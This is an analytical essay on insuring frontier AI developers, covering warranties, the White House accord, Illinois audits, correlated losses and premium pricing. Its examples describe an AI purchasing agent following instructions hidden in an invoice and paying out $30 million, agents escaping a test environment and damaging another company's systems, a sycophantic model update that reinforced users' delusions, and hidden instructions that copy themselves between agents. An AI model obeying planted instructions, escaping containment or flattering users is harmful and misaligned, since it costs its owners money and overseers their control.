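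The underwriter reads these records before selling the policy, and after a loss the claims adjuster uses them to compare what the company did with what it said it would do. The records can also show that the company isn't applying a control it claims to have. For example, if staff approved 10,000 payments in a row and rejected none, either the agent made no mistakes or staff weren't reading the requests.

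A frontier developer can easily promise too much. OpenAI had switched off many safety restrictions for the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A signed statement that a developer's agents always run with safeguards would be false during any test like that. The developer would do better to name the systems each promise applies to, as scheduled-model policies do, and make separate promises about testing.

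### Four kinds of promise

If a promise proves false, the consequences depend on its legal type. US insurance law varies by state, so the table uses New York as its main American example. The English column follows general contract law and the Insurance Act 2015, which softened much harsher earlier rules.

| Type | Meaning | Remedy in the United States | Remedy in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A statement made to obtain the policy | If it was false and material, the insurer can rescind, which cancels the policy from the start | Depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth |
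| Warranty | A promise in the policy that something is true or will stay true | In New York, the insurer can refuse a claim only if the breach materially increased the risk of that kind of loss | Cover stops until the buyer corrects the breach |
| Condition precedent | Something the buyer must do before the insurer has to pay | New York treats a condition about the state of the risk as a warranty; for late notice of a claim, many states make the insurer show harm, though less often under claims-made policies | The insurer can refuse the claim, usually without showing harm |
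| Continuing duty | A promise to keep doing something during the policy period | Usually what the policy specifies, such as a higher price or cancellation | Damages for the loss the breach caused, unless the policy makes the duty a warranty or condition precedent |

Insurers often make the application part of the policy, and the buyer's answers may then become warranties. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith who helps companies recover insurance money, advises buyers to prevent this by adding requirements that a misstatement be material and that the buyer knew of it. The English Act does not let a general clause turn application answers into warranties, even if both sides agree to it, but an insurer can still write a specific warranty into the policy.

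Before a policy starts, English law requires a business to disclose material facts that its senior managers know or that a reasonable search would reveal, even if the insurer never asks. In the United States, a buyer generally only has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully. But California's Insurance Code lets an insurer rescind a policy for concealment "whether intentional or unintentional", so a buyer there can lose cover over an honest mistake.

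Insurers have gone to court over these statements. In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the policyholder, an electronics manufacturer, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). According to Travelers, the company used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the rescission that summer.

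### One model change and one loss

Suppose a developer applies in November for a tech E&O policy that will start on 1 January, with a $50 million limit and a $5 million retention. Its risk manager signs a statement that a person approves every payment above $10,000 that the company's AI purchasing agent makes. The statement is true. On 1 June the developer replaces the agent's model, and its engineers forget to switch the approval step back on. On 10 August the agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in an invoice and pays out $30 million of a customer's money. The customer sues the developer and wins the full amount.

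If the statement was only a representation, the insurer owes $25 million, because the statement was true in November. The insurer would check what the developer knew then, and if managers had already planned a version without the approval step, it could argue that the application was misleading.

If the developer warranted that the approval step would stay in place all year, it will probably collect nothing. In New York, the insurer can show that the missing step materially increased the risk of this kind of loss. In England, the breach suspended the cover on 1 June. If the engineers had restored the step on 1 August, cover would have resumed and the insurer would owe the $25 million, unless the loss came from something during the breach, such as the criminal's invoice arriving in July.

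The type of loss matters too. If the August lawsuit had been about a defamatory answer, the missing payment check could not have increased the risk of that loss, so an English insurer would have to pay. New York's statute gives a similar result if the policy covers distinct kinds of loss. However, English law lets a business give up most of these protections if the wording is clear and the insurer draws attention to it beforehand, so the developer's lawyers should look for such a clause in any policy governed by English law.

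Now suppose the November statement was false from the start, because the approval step had never covered customers on an older version of the product. The risk manager was careless but not dishonest. The insurer charged a $4 million premium and can show that it would have charged $6 million had it known. In England it pays the proportion of the claim that the premium bears to the correct one:

$25 million × (4 ÷ 6) ≈ $16.7 million

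If the insurer would have refused the risk, it can cancel the policy, return the premium and pay nothing. If the manager lied, the insurer can also keep the premium. New York has no such sliding scale. A misstatement is material there if the truth would have led the insurer to refuse "such contract", and courts have generally taken this to include refusing to sell at the price it charged. The insurer could then rescind the policy, return the $4 million premium and pay nothing, and the developer would also lose cover for every other lawsuit that year.

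### What negotiated wording changes

Halbreich recommends three protections: a requirement that a misstatement be knowing and material, limits on whose misstatement affects whom, and an agreement by the insurer not to rescind the whole policy. A developer also needs a clause about model changes. These protections help to different degrees in the August case.

A knowledge qualifier limits the risk manager's statement to what he or she knew. It helps the developer if the statement was wrong in November. It doesn't help with the June mistake if the policy contains a separate warranty that the approval step will stay in place, so the developer has to add the same qualifier to that warranty.

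A materiality requirement doesn't help the developer here, because the missing approval step contributed directly to the loss. It would help if the broken promise were unrelated to the loss, such as a promise to update the incident plan every quarter.

Severability keeps one insured's false statement or knowledge from affecting the others' cover. Suppose the chief technology officer knew in November that the approval step had gaps, but the other directors did not. Under a D&O policy with full severability, the chief technology officer loses cover and the other directors keep theirs. The company loses cover only if one of a few named officers knew.

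The notice clause matters most. It could require the developer to tell the insurer within 30 days of replacing a model and keep the cover in force meanwhile. Suppose the developer gives notice on 20 June, and the insurer asks for new tests by 31 August and keeps the existing terms until then. The loss on 10 August falls within that period, so the insurer pays $25 million. The clause should also set a penalty for missed notice that leaves the developer insured. If the penalty raised the retention to $15 million, the insurer would still pay $15 million.

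Insurers have good reasons to resist some of this. They set the premium on the assumption that a person would check payments, and a company whose managers avoid asking questions would benefit from a knowledge qualifier. Insurers could address the second concern by requiring the signer to describe how staff report problems to risk management, which Halbreich mentions as a companion to the qualifier. A stricter insurer could require the signer to ask named teams before signing. An insurer could also reasonably refuse to extend existing terms to a much more capable model that it has not examined.

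The parties also have to agree on what counts as a major change. A frontier developer may alter its models every week, so requiring it to report every update would be unworkable. The parties could start with the triggers AIUC suggests for reassessing a system, such as a new underlying model or new permissions.

Halbreich advises companies to start collecting answers several months before renewal, because a risk manager seldom knows what every product team is running. They should also ask about products due in the next policy period. At a frontier developer, the most important of these may be an unreleased model that few employees know about. It is safer for the signer to state which policies the company has than to vouch that everyone follows them. An insurer learns less from the weaker statement, so it may also ask for an outside audit.

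### The White House accord and David Sacks's remark

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and try to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access.
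- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord is voluntary. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it contains no penalties, sets no detailed standards for the tests, and names no auditors. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly and set standards. The article's author, who used to work on binding national security agreements with companies for the US government, says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" at once.

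An insurer could fix that by writing the four layers into a policy as promises, with a consequence for breaking each one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, suggested another way insurance could help enforce the accord. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote on social media that an insurer could in some circumstances deny D&O cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the accord. This fits his wider position, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approvals.

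Sacks's remark is plausible because D&O policies are usually claims-made and often exclude problems the buyer already knew about. Suppose that in March a developer's internal team reports to a board committee that agents are escaping their test environment. In June the company renews its D&O policy, and an officer signs a statement that no director knows of anything likely to lead to a claim. In September the agents damage another company's systems and shareholders sue. The insurer can show that several directors had read the report before the officer signed.

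Severability would help less than usual here because it protects uninformed directors, and the accord's fourth layer is designed to keep directors informed. Members of the safety committee would be the most exposed.

The developer can avoid losing cover by filing a "notice of circumstances", which most claims-made policies allow. If it describes the March problem to its current insurer before June, any resulting claim counts under the old policy, even if the lawsuit comes a year later. The insurer may reject a vague notice, so the developer would have to say what happened and who might sue. It would also have to tell the next insurer, which might then exclude the problem from the new policy.

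According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026), Nvidia's D&O insurance covers its leaders against securities lawsuits but not the company itself. An insurer's refusal of cover would therefore affect only the leaders, and Nvidia could normally reimburse them. Directors are more personally exposed in shareholders' derivative suits, where Delaware law generally does not let a company reimburse them for settlements or judgments.

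Plaintiffs could use the same internal report against the directors. Delaware directors have a duty, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, to set up a system for overseeing serious risks and not to ignore its warnings. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* says that no final Delaware decision has yet applied this duty to failures of AI governance. Securities suits already rely on similar allegations. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which investors in the lender Upstart claim that managers praised its AI model in public while knowing it was badly calibrated.

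Sacks's mechanism could also discourage honest reporting. An engineer who knows that directors might lose their insurance over a written warning may raise the concern in conversation instead, or a lawyer may ask for softer wording. A policy could reduce this pressure by stating that an internal safety report does not by itself count as prior knowledge if the company investigated promptly and recorded what it did. The insurer could still refuse to cover a company that read the warning and ignored it.

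### Audits required by law

Illinois will require something close to the accord's third layer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's new AI safety act. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York regulate the same companies but do not require an annual audit.

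The auditor must have demonstrated technical expertise in frontier model safety. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

The audit would give an underwriter an outside assessment of the developer's controls that the developer could not easily refuse to commission. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, including a safety framework the developer writes itself, and does not estimate how often the models will cause harm. The act is also about catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage from one incident. A developer could therefore pass the audit and still lose a customer's $30 million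 through a missing approval step.

Redactions in an audit report may remove the details an insurer most needs, so the insurer should ask to see the full report in confidence. The developer should make sure its promises match the auditor's standard. If it warrants that it complies with all AI laws and the auditor finds one small deviation, it has broken the warranty even if the auditor concludes that it substantially complied. The developer also has to disclose a deviation in the report when it renews its policies.

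Annual audits do not solve the problem of a model that changes between audits. The act also requires a developer to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. An insurer could use that publication as the trigger for the notice clause, so both sides would know which changes count. This trigger would miss models that the developer uses only internally.

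The Illinois penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. For a company with billions in revenue, losing insurance or a customer over a bad audit could cost more than the fine.

The quality of an audit depends on the auditor. Crowell & Moring report that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. An insurer could accept only auditors validated through that process, so that it would not have to judge each firm itself. AIUC's warning about relying on a few assessors would still apply.

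### Do these conditions make insured firms safer?

Insurance reduces a company's reason to be careful, while conditions in the policy increase it. Trout asks when the conditions have the larger effect, a result he calls a net regulatory effect. He first looks for reasons a company would take too little care without insurance, then asks whether insurers are likely to correct them.

The clearest reason a developer might not adopt a worthwhile control on its own is that it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an approval system costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents an average of $20 million of losses a year, so it is worth buying. But a developer with only $300 million in assets would save an average of $6 million a year and has no financial reason to pay $10 million. If the law made that developer carry $1 billion of cover,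 the insurer would bear the loss. The insurer could refuse to sell the policy without the approval system, or take up to $20 million off the premium for it.

The effect reverses for a rich developer that buys $1 billion of cover at a fixed price with no conditions. The developer can save $10 million by dropping the system, and the insurer pays for any accident.

Policies of the size now available do little to encourage or discourage a developer from adopting controls. With a $300 million policy, the approval system would save the insurer $6 million a year, too little to fund a discount that covered the system's cost. A developer able to pay the remaining $700 million would save $14 million a year and should buy the system anyway.

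Trout thinks frontier developers have other reasons to take too little care, even when they can pay for their accidents. They are racing for market share, much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals, and young companies with optimistic founders tend to underestimate rare events. He expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and less with failures that harm customers, since a company already loses business over those.

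He concludes that whether insurers reduce harm depends on the kind of buyer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. He cites critics' examples of insurers that failed to coordinate, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He does not think the market will produce the right conditions by itself, so he wants a law that requires catastrophic cover. Allen, who is more worried about the present direction, says insurance has become the most important practical regulator of AI use in the United States, and that it regulates "by withdrawal". An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask a developer for controls.

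The nearest evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for measures such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. On the $4 million premium in the earlier example, a 25% discount would save $1 million, which would not pay for an expensive control. Refusing to sell cover is a stronger incentive, but a client can sign a statement that it has a control when it doesn't, as Travelers alleged in its case against International Control Services. Some cyber insurers have better loss ratios, and losses have grown more slowly at insured German firms, but this could be because insurers chose safer clients rather than because they made their clients safer.

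Two findings in the cyber literature count against the optimistic view. Insurance can attract criminals, because a ransomware gang may expect an insured company to pay. Trout and colleagues also report signs that companies and insurers, worried about lawsuits, sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide what investigators find. The second problem seems more serious for AI developers, because the industry still has much to learn from its accidents.

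Supporters have a better precedent in electrical safety. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and building codes later adopted many of its standards. In 1996 it published a standard for a device that cuts the power when a wire starts to spark, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Wiring and appliances also improved in other ways over those years, so the device does not account for the whole decline. The approach also depended on a government requirement and on equipment that changed slowly.

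The loss of an ordinary liability policy is a weak threat to a developer with more than $100 billion in cash. D&O cover may be the exception, because it protects the people who decide whether to release a model. This makes Sacks's remark more important than the size of the policies would suggest, and makes it more important that directors do not respond by discouraging written warnings. In aviation, which has dealt with a similar problem, pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous database of this kind for AI incidents. An insurer could offer its own version by agreeing not to refuse a claim because of a fault that the developer reported and repaired within a set time.

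## Correlated losses, limits and price

Controls can make an accident at one company less likely, but they do little about a fault in a model that thousands of insured companies share. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. An insurer deciding how much cover to sell a frontier developer therefore has to consider what a fault in the developer's model would cost it under both that policy and those it has sold to the developer's customers.

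Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, as aicentral reports, but not a correlated loss. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Criddle and Harris (2025) quote him as saying that insurers "can't afford to pay" for an AI provider's mistake that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Infosecurity Magazine describes such a loss as 10,000 claims all caused by one provider's error.

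The problem is the uncertain size of the total loss rather than the number of claims. Ten thousand claims of $50,000 come to $500 million, which Kalinich thinks insurers could absorb from one company. But insurers know the limits of a single company's policies in advance. When a shared model fails, they could owe up to the combined limits of every affected customer. If 10,000 customers each have $5 million of cover, that is $50 billion. Insurers would almost certainly owe much less, but they have no good way of estimating how much less.

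Kalinich (2025), in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, told a US Senate subcommittee that correlated risks are difficult to price, underwrite and reinsure "using existing structures". He was describing a wider danger, in which AI causes job losses, market turmoil and many liability claims at the same time, without any single provider having to make a mistake. Kalinich works for Aon, which earns its money by arranging cover, so he has no obvious commercial reason to call a risk uninsurable.

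### Shared causes

The usual evidence of concentration is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80% of the market for supplying models to businesses. Trout and colleagues sometimes describe this as a share of deployments and sometimes as a share of the market for API access, which lets other companies' software call a model. Neither is a share of insured losses. A bank that spends millions on a model to sort its emails adds a lot to the market figure but little to insurers' exposure. Trout and colleagues also say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of deployed agents relies on these three providers, so the 80% figure is only a rough guide to how much insurers could lose at once.

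A shared fault can occur while a system is running normally, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI deliberately updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic, for instance in reinforcing their delusions. A provider can also change its customers' risks by retiring a model that many of them use.

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty software update crashed computers around the world, gives some idea of how large correlated losses can be. Trout and colleagues put the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within hours, whereas a model's errors might go unnoticed for months.

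Correlated losses are less of a danger at present because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Providers also fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly. The worst attacks have so far appeared only in researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues conclude that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, though they expect that to change quickly.

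The backups help much more against outages than against wrong answers. A company switches providers when its model stops responding, but if the model gets a tax rule wrong, customers may file returns based on its advice for a whole season before anyone notices.

Others in the market are more worried. Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that existing methods do not model this well (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Baiju Devani, a co-founder of Armilla, thinks such an event will happen and only its timing is uncertain (Insurance Business, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). Chubb, which sells the older kinds of policy, tells risk managers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic" as companies depend more on their suppliers.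 These are informed opinions about something that has not yet happened on a large scale.

Model providers are only one of the shared causes that Trout and colleagues identify. The table compares their list with the upstream-provider exclusion they recommend. The last column is an interpretation, since the result would depend on the policy's wording.

| Shared cause | Example | Would an upstream-provider exclusion apply? |
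|---|---|---|
| A model provider's fault | An update that makes a model agree with users' delusions | Yes |
| A cloud outage | A failure at one of the three companies that supply about 60% of cloud computing | Only if the wording includes the provider's own suppliers |
| A flaw in a popular application | A weakness, found by researchers, that could have leaked customer data from every Salesforce Agentforce agent | No, because the fault is in the application |
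| A weakness common to most models | Hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent | Arguable |
| A change in the law | A court ruling that widens liability for AI companies | No |
| Agents reacting to each other | A feedback loop between different companies' agents, like a stock-market flash crash | Probably not, because no single model has failed |

A change in the law is the most important source of correlated losses for an insurer that covers several frontier developers. Suppose it insures five developers that all trained on copyrighted books, and an appeal court rules that this was unlawful. All five could face claims in the same year, even though their models share no code and none has malfunctioned. In the 1980s, the US general liability market nearly collapsed, partly because courts changed liability law in ways insurers had not predicted. Technical testing would not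 warn an underwriter of such a change, and backup models would not reduce the losses.

### Clauses that respond to accumulation

The upstream-provider exclusion protects insurers of firms that use AI. To apply it, the insurer has to show that the model caused the loss and that the customer's own set-up did not. Trout and colleagues describe how a claims adjuster might do this by rerunning the customer's prompts on the bare model, without the customer's instructions and tools. If the bare model makes the same mistake, the fault is probably upstream. The adjuster also checks the customer's instructions, any extra training data and the documents the customer's system retrieved.

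The method has limits. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one rerun proves little. The provider may also have retired the version involved by the time the claim is made. The adjuster may therefore need the provider's help, but the provider has little incentive to produce evidence that its model was at fault.

Some insurers use a different exclusion, for events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Suppose a clinic loses $2 million because a model miscoded its bills. Its insurer would pay if the clinic were the only victim, but would refuse if 5,000 other clinics had also lost money using the same model, even though the clinic's own conduct was identical. A buyer offered this clause would need to know how many victims count as "many" and who has to prove the number. Cyber insurers have sometimes used a sublimit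 for catastrophes, which in this case would give the clinic at least some payment.

Neither exclusion makes sense in the developer's own policy, because the developer is the upstream provider and excluding failures of its model would remove most of what it wants to insure. Its insurers can instead cap what the policy pays for one event (a per-event limit) and for all events in a year (an annual aggregate). These caps don't prevent a shared failure, but the insurer knows in advance the most it can lose on that developer.

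Contracts shift some correlated losses to the developer. Leung and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect customers against certain claims, mainly about intellectual property in a model's output. They call these promises narrow, because no provider will accept open-ended liability for every use of its model. This is compatible with the uncapped indemnities Anthropic disclosed to investors, since a promise can cover few kinds of claim without capping the amount. If a model reproduces the same protected text for 1,000 customers, a developer that has made such promises could receive 1,000 requests for payment.

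### Forty claims: one event, four or forty

The effect of a per-event limit depends on how the policy's aggregation clause counts events. Stewarts notes that thousands of agent actions might count as one event, several attacks, or a series of events with one cause, and that this classification can make cover very valuable or worthless.

Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model on a dataset that misstates some tax rules. Ten business customers use each version. All forty lose money, and each wins $8 million from the developer, for a total of $320 million. The developer's policy has a $10 million retention and a $100 million limit per event, and a $300 million annual aggregate limit.

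If the clause joins losses that have the same original cause, the bad dataset makes them one event. If it treats each faulty version as an event, there are four. If each customer's loss is an event, there are forty. For each event the insurer pays the total of the claims minus $10 million, up to $100 million:

| Number of equal events | Claims per event | Insurer pays per event | Insurer pays in total | Developer pays |
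|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320 million | $100 million | $100 million | $220 million |
| 2 | $160 million | $100 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $70 million | $280 million | $40 million |
| 10 | $32 million | $22 million | $220 million | $100 million |
| 40 | $8 million | Nothing | Nothing | $320 million |

The developer does badly at both ends of the table. With one event, the limit caps what it recovers. With forty, a separate retention applies to each claim, and because no claim is larger than the retention, the developer recovers nothing.

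Larger claims would reverse the parties' positions, so that the developer would prefer forty events and the insurer one. If each customer had won $30 million instead of $8 million, the insurer would owe $20 million on each of forty events, or $800 million, which the annual aggregate would cut to $300 million. If the claims counted as one event, it would still pay only $100 million. Neither side knows when it signs the policy which kind of loss will occur, so each has some reason to want a clear rule.

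English courts generally read "originating cause" more widely than "event", so using "originating cause" makes it easier to combine the forty claims. Trout and colleagues suggest naming the unifying factor in the contract. This would settle how to count the claims, but somebody would still have to prove that the bad dataset caused the errors, and tracing a wrong answer back to its training data is difficult.

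A developer can also ask for a yearly cap on its retentions. With a $40 million cap and forty separate claims of $8 million each, the developer would pay the first five and the insurer would pay $280 million for the other 35. Without the cap, the insurer would pay nothing, so it would want a much higher premium to include it.

Every layer of the tower has to use the same rule for counting events. Suppose a second insurer provides $200 million above the first insurer's $100 million. If both policies treat the losses as one event, the first insurer pays $100 million and the second pays $200 million, leaving the developer to cover $20 million. If the second policy instead treats them as forty events, none is large enough to reach its layer, and the second insurer pays nothing. The developer would then collect only $100 million from policies with combined limits of $300 million.

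### What a $50 million policy might cost

Correlation also affects the price of cover, even if the average loss stays the same. A simple formula for an insurer's premium is:

Premium = (expected loss + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − expense share)

The expected loss is the average the insurer will pay in a year. Capital is the money it keeps available in case losses are worse than average, and the investors who provide that money want a return on it. The expense share covers brokers' commissions, staff and other costs.

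These figures are illustrative and don't come from any insurer. The policy pays either its full $50 million limit or nothing. The example uses two yearly chances of a full loss, 0.5% and 5%. Capital costs 8% a year, and expenses take 30% of the premium. At a 0.5% chance, with capital equal to 10% of the limit, the expected loss is $0.25 million and the $5 million of capital costs $0.4 million. The premium is therefore $0.65 million ÷ 0.7, or about $0.9 million.

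| Yearly chance of a full loss | Premium if the insurer holds 10% of the limit | Premium if it holds the whole limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About $0.9 million | About $6.1 million |
| 5% | About $4.1 million | About $9.3 million |

To see why an insurer might hold such different amounts of capital, suppose it sells 100 of these policies, each with a $50 million limit. Capital of 10% of the total limits is $500 million, enough for ten full losses. If losses are independent and each policy has a 5% chance of one per year, the insurer expects five a year and will have more than ten in about one year out of 90. If the chance is 0.5%, it will practically never have more than ten. But if all 100 policyholders depend on one model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer owes either nothing or $5 billion. It then needs about ten times the capital, even though the average loss per policy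 hasn't changed.

Real portfolios lie between these extremes, and an insurer needs a model of accumulation to know where. Trout and colleagues want risk-modelling firms to write AI disaster scenarios and use them to estimate the loss insurers should expect once in 100 or 250 years, as the firms already do for hurricanes and some cyberattacks. Until credible estimates exist, an underwriter quoting for a developer has to guess both the capital figure and the chance of a loss. The capital figure matters more in the example, where holding the whole limit as capital adds about $5.1 million to the premium and raising the chance of a loss tenfold adds about $3.2 million.

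An underwriter who cannot tell safe developers from dangerous ones may also lose the safe ones. Suppose half of applicants have a 0.5% chance of a full loss and half have a 5% chance. The average is 2.75%, so with 10% capital the insurer would charge everyone about $2.5 million. A safe developer would pay almost three times its proper price and, if it has plenty of cash, may prefer to go without insurance. The insurer is then left with the dangerous half, which it should have charged $4.1 million each. Trout and colleagues consider the danger of this adverse selection high for AI agents because applicants know much more about their systems than insurers do.

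A frontier developer could afford any of these prices. At the highest rate in the table, $1 billion of cover would cost about $186 million a year, and Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Leung and colleagues argue that a premium covering the largest correlated loss would exceed anything a buyer would plausibly pay. Their argument is convincing for the whole market's loss, which has no upper bound while the number of customers keeps growing, but not for one policy with a fixed limit.

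Whether the developer should buy this cover is less clear. If the annual chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.5% and the insurer holds the whole limit as capital, $1 billion of cover costs about $121 million a year and pays out $5 million a year on average. A developer that can survive a $1 billion loss would need another reason to buy at that price, such as reassuring investors or regulators.

### Published premiums

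No public source appears to give the premium that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer pays for AI cover. The only published prices appear to be in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. It reports that separate AI policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, for limits of $2 million to $50 million.

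The range does not match particular premiums with particular limits, so it cannot give a reliable rate on line (the premium divided by the limit). If, for example, a policy with a $50 million limit cost $500,000, the rate on line would be 1%. Under the illustrative formula, 30% of that premium would go to expenses, leaving $350,000. That would be less than the $400,000 cost of holding 10% of the limit as capital, even before the insurer paid any claims.

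The example's assumptions may be too cautious, since an insurer with a lot of unrelated business needs less extra capital for one more policy. The highest premium may also be for a policy with a lower limit. Or insurers may charge for ordinary, separate failures and exclude correlated ones. That would fit the upstream-provider exclusions that Trout and colleagues describe, but the published range can't confirm it. These are prices for a broad mix of companies, so they are very weak evidence of what a frontier developer would pay.

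A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, offers some evidence of what other companies would pay. According to Trout and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the business leaders surveyed said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. For a company already paying $4 million a year, 10% is $400,000, less than half the lowest price in the example. The respondents also made no commitment to buy the cover.

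### What the other terms reveal

Without prices, outsiders have to learn what they can from limits, sublimits, exclusions and the questions insurers ask. Each of these is ambiguous.

The largest public limit on a separate AI policy is $50 million. Kalinich says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, but his figure is for the whole industry, which can stack several insurers' policies in a tower. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, though one source disputed this. These limits are consistent with his view that a single large loss is manageable, but they don't confirm it.

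A small limit could mean at least three things:

- Capital is scarce. Insurers might be comfortable with the average loss but unwilling to commit much money to losses that could all arrive together. Kalinich's statement that the sector does not "yet" have enough capacity for model providers fits this reading.
- Insurers do not know the odds. Kalinich told the Senate that they lack the loss data to underwrite some AI risks with confidence, and his examples include hallucinations and the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers need cover for both.
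- Insurers think a large loss is likely. In that case a high price would normally accompany the small limit.

These explanations can all be true at once, and Kalinich's remarks support the first two. Changes in limits over time are just as hard to interpret. Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. It may have learned that the risk was lower than it feared, or it may have found more insurers willing to share the risk.

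Sublimits are even harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a tower that provides $5 million of cyber cover but only $500,000 for an AI claim. If there were a 5% chance each year of an AI loss of $5 million or more, the sublimit would cut the expected annual cost from $250,000 to $25,000. With so little at stake, the insurer can be badly wrong about the odds without losing much, so it may never have estimated them. A sublimit shows that the insurer wanted to limit its loss, but not whether it thought a loss was likely.

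An exclusion suggests that an insurer is not confident in its estimate of the risk, because a confident insurer could charge more instead. Willis research described by Insurance Business found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either expressly covering it or excluding it absolutely. Many insurers therefore seem to either accept the risk or refuse it, with fewer trying to find a price in between.

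The pattern has exceptions. Fenwick reports that some insurers have raised premiums or examined applicants more closely, and Kalinich told the Senate that new AI endorsements typically cost extra, with the amount depending on the buyer's documented controls. Insurers may also exclude a risk that they could price. An insurer with 50,000 small policies, for example, might find it cheaper to attach one standard exclusion than to assess how each customer uses AI. That reason doesn't apply to a frontier developer, whose insurers negotiate every term and could set whatever premium they chose.

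Ross says Testudo's quotes depend partly on who supplies the underlying model. The supplier could matter because some models make more mistakes, or because Testudo wants to avoid having too many customers on one model. Kalinich says that validation procedures, audit trails, work to reduce bias, and the ability to explain decisions also affect the price or breadth of cover. All these factors describe companies that use AI, and no public source appears to show how much each one changes a premium.

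Trout and colleagues propose a fuller pricing method. They multiply the cost of an average incident by its probability and by how much the buyer uses AI, adjust for the system's design, the industry it is used in, and accumulation risk, and then divide by one minus the insurer's profit margin. The probability comes from tests until insurers have enough claims data. Trout and colleagues concede that the accumulation adjustment is the most uncertain part and the one traditional actuarial methods help with least. For a frontier developer, it may also be the largest part.

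A premium based on use can rise much faster than the number of incidents. AIUC's analysis of public data found that from 2023 to 2025 AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents roughly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. At a fixed price per unit of use, the premium of a developer whose use grew at that rate would have risen about twentyfold, while a fixed annual premium would not have risen at all. AIUC warns that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and incident counts don't show whether incidents became more expensive.

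Nuclear insurance suggests that underwriters can price a rare risk without a long history of claims. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers were pricing incidents accurately by the 1970s with very little data, and credit their engineers and on-site inspections. Those insurers also vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. But inspection findings may go out of date sooner for AI, because a reactor stays much the same for decades, while a developer may replace its main model before the policy expires.

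A broker could investigate why limits are small by asking several insurers to quote for the same developer at $50 million, $200 million and $500 million. If the price per dollar of cover fell in the higher layers, as it does in an ordinary tower, but insurers offered nothing above some amount, they would probably be short of capital. If the price per dollar rose, that would suggest that they feared one very large loss or were charging heavily for the capital needed to cover it. Widely different quotes for the same layer would suggest that insurers didn't know how to price the risk. Aon and Marsh may already have quotes like these, but neither has published any.
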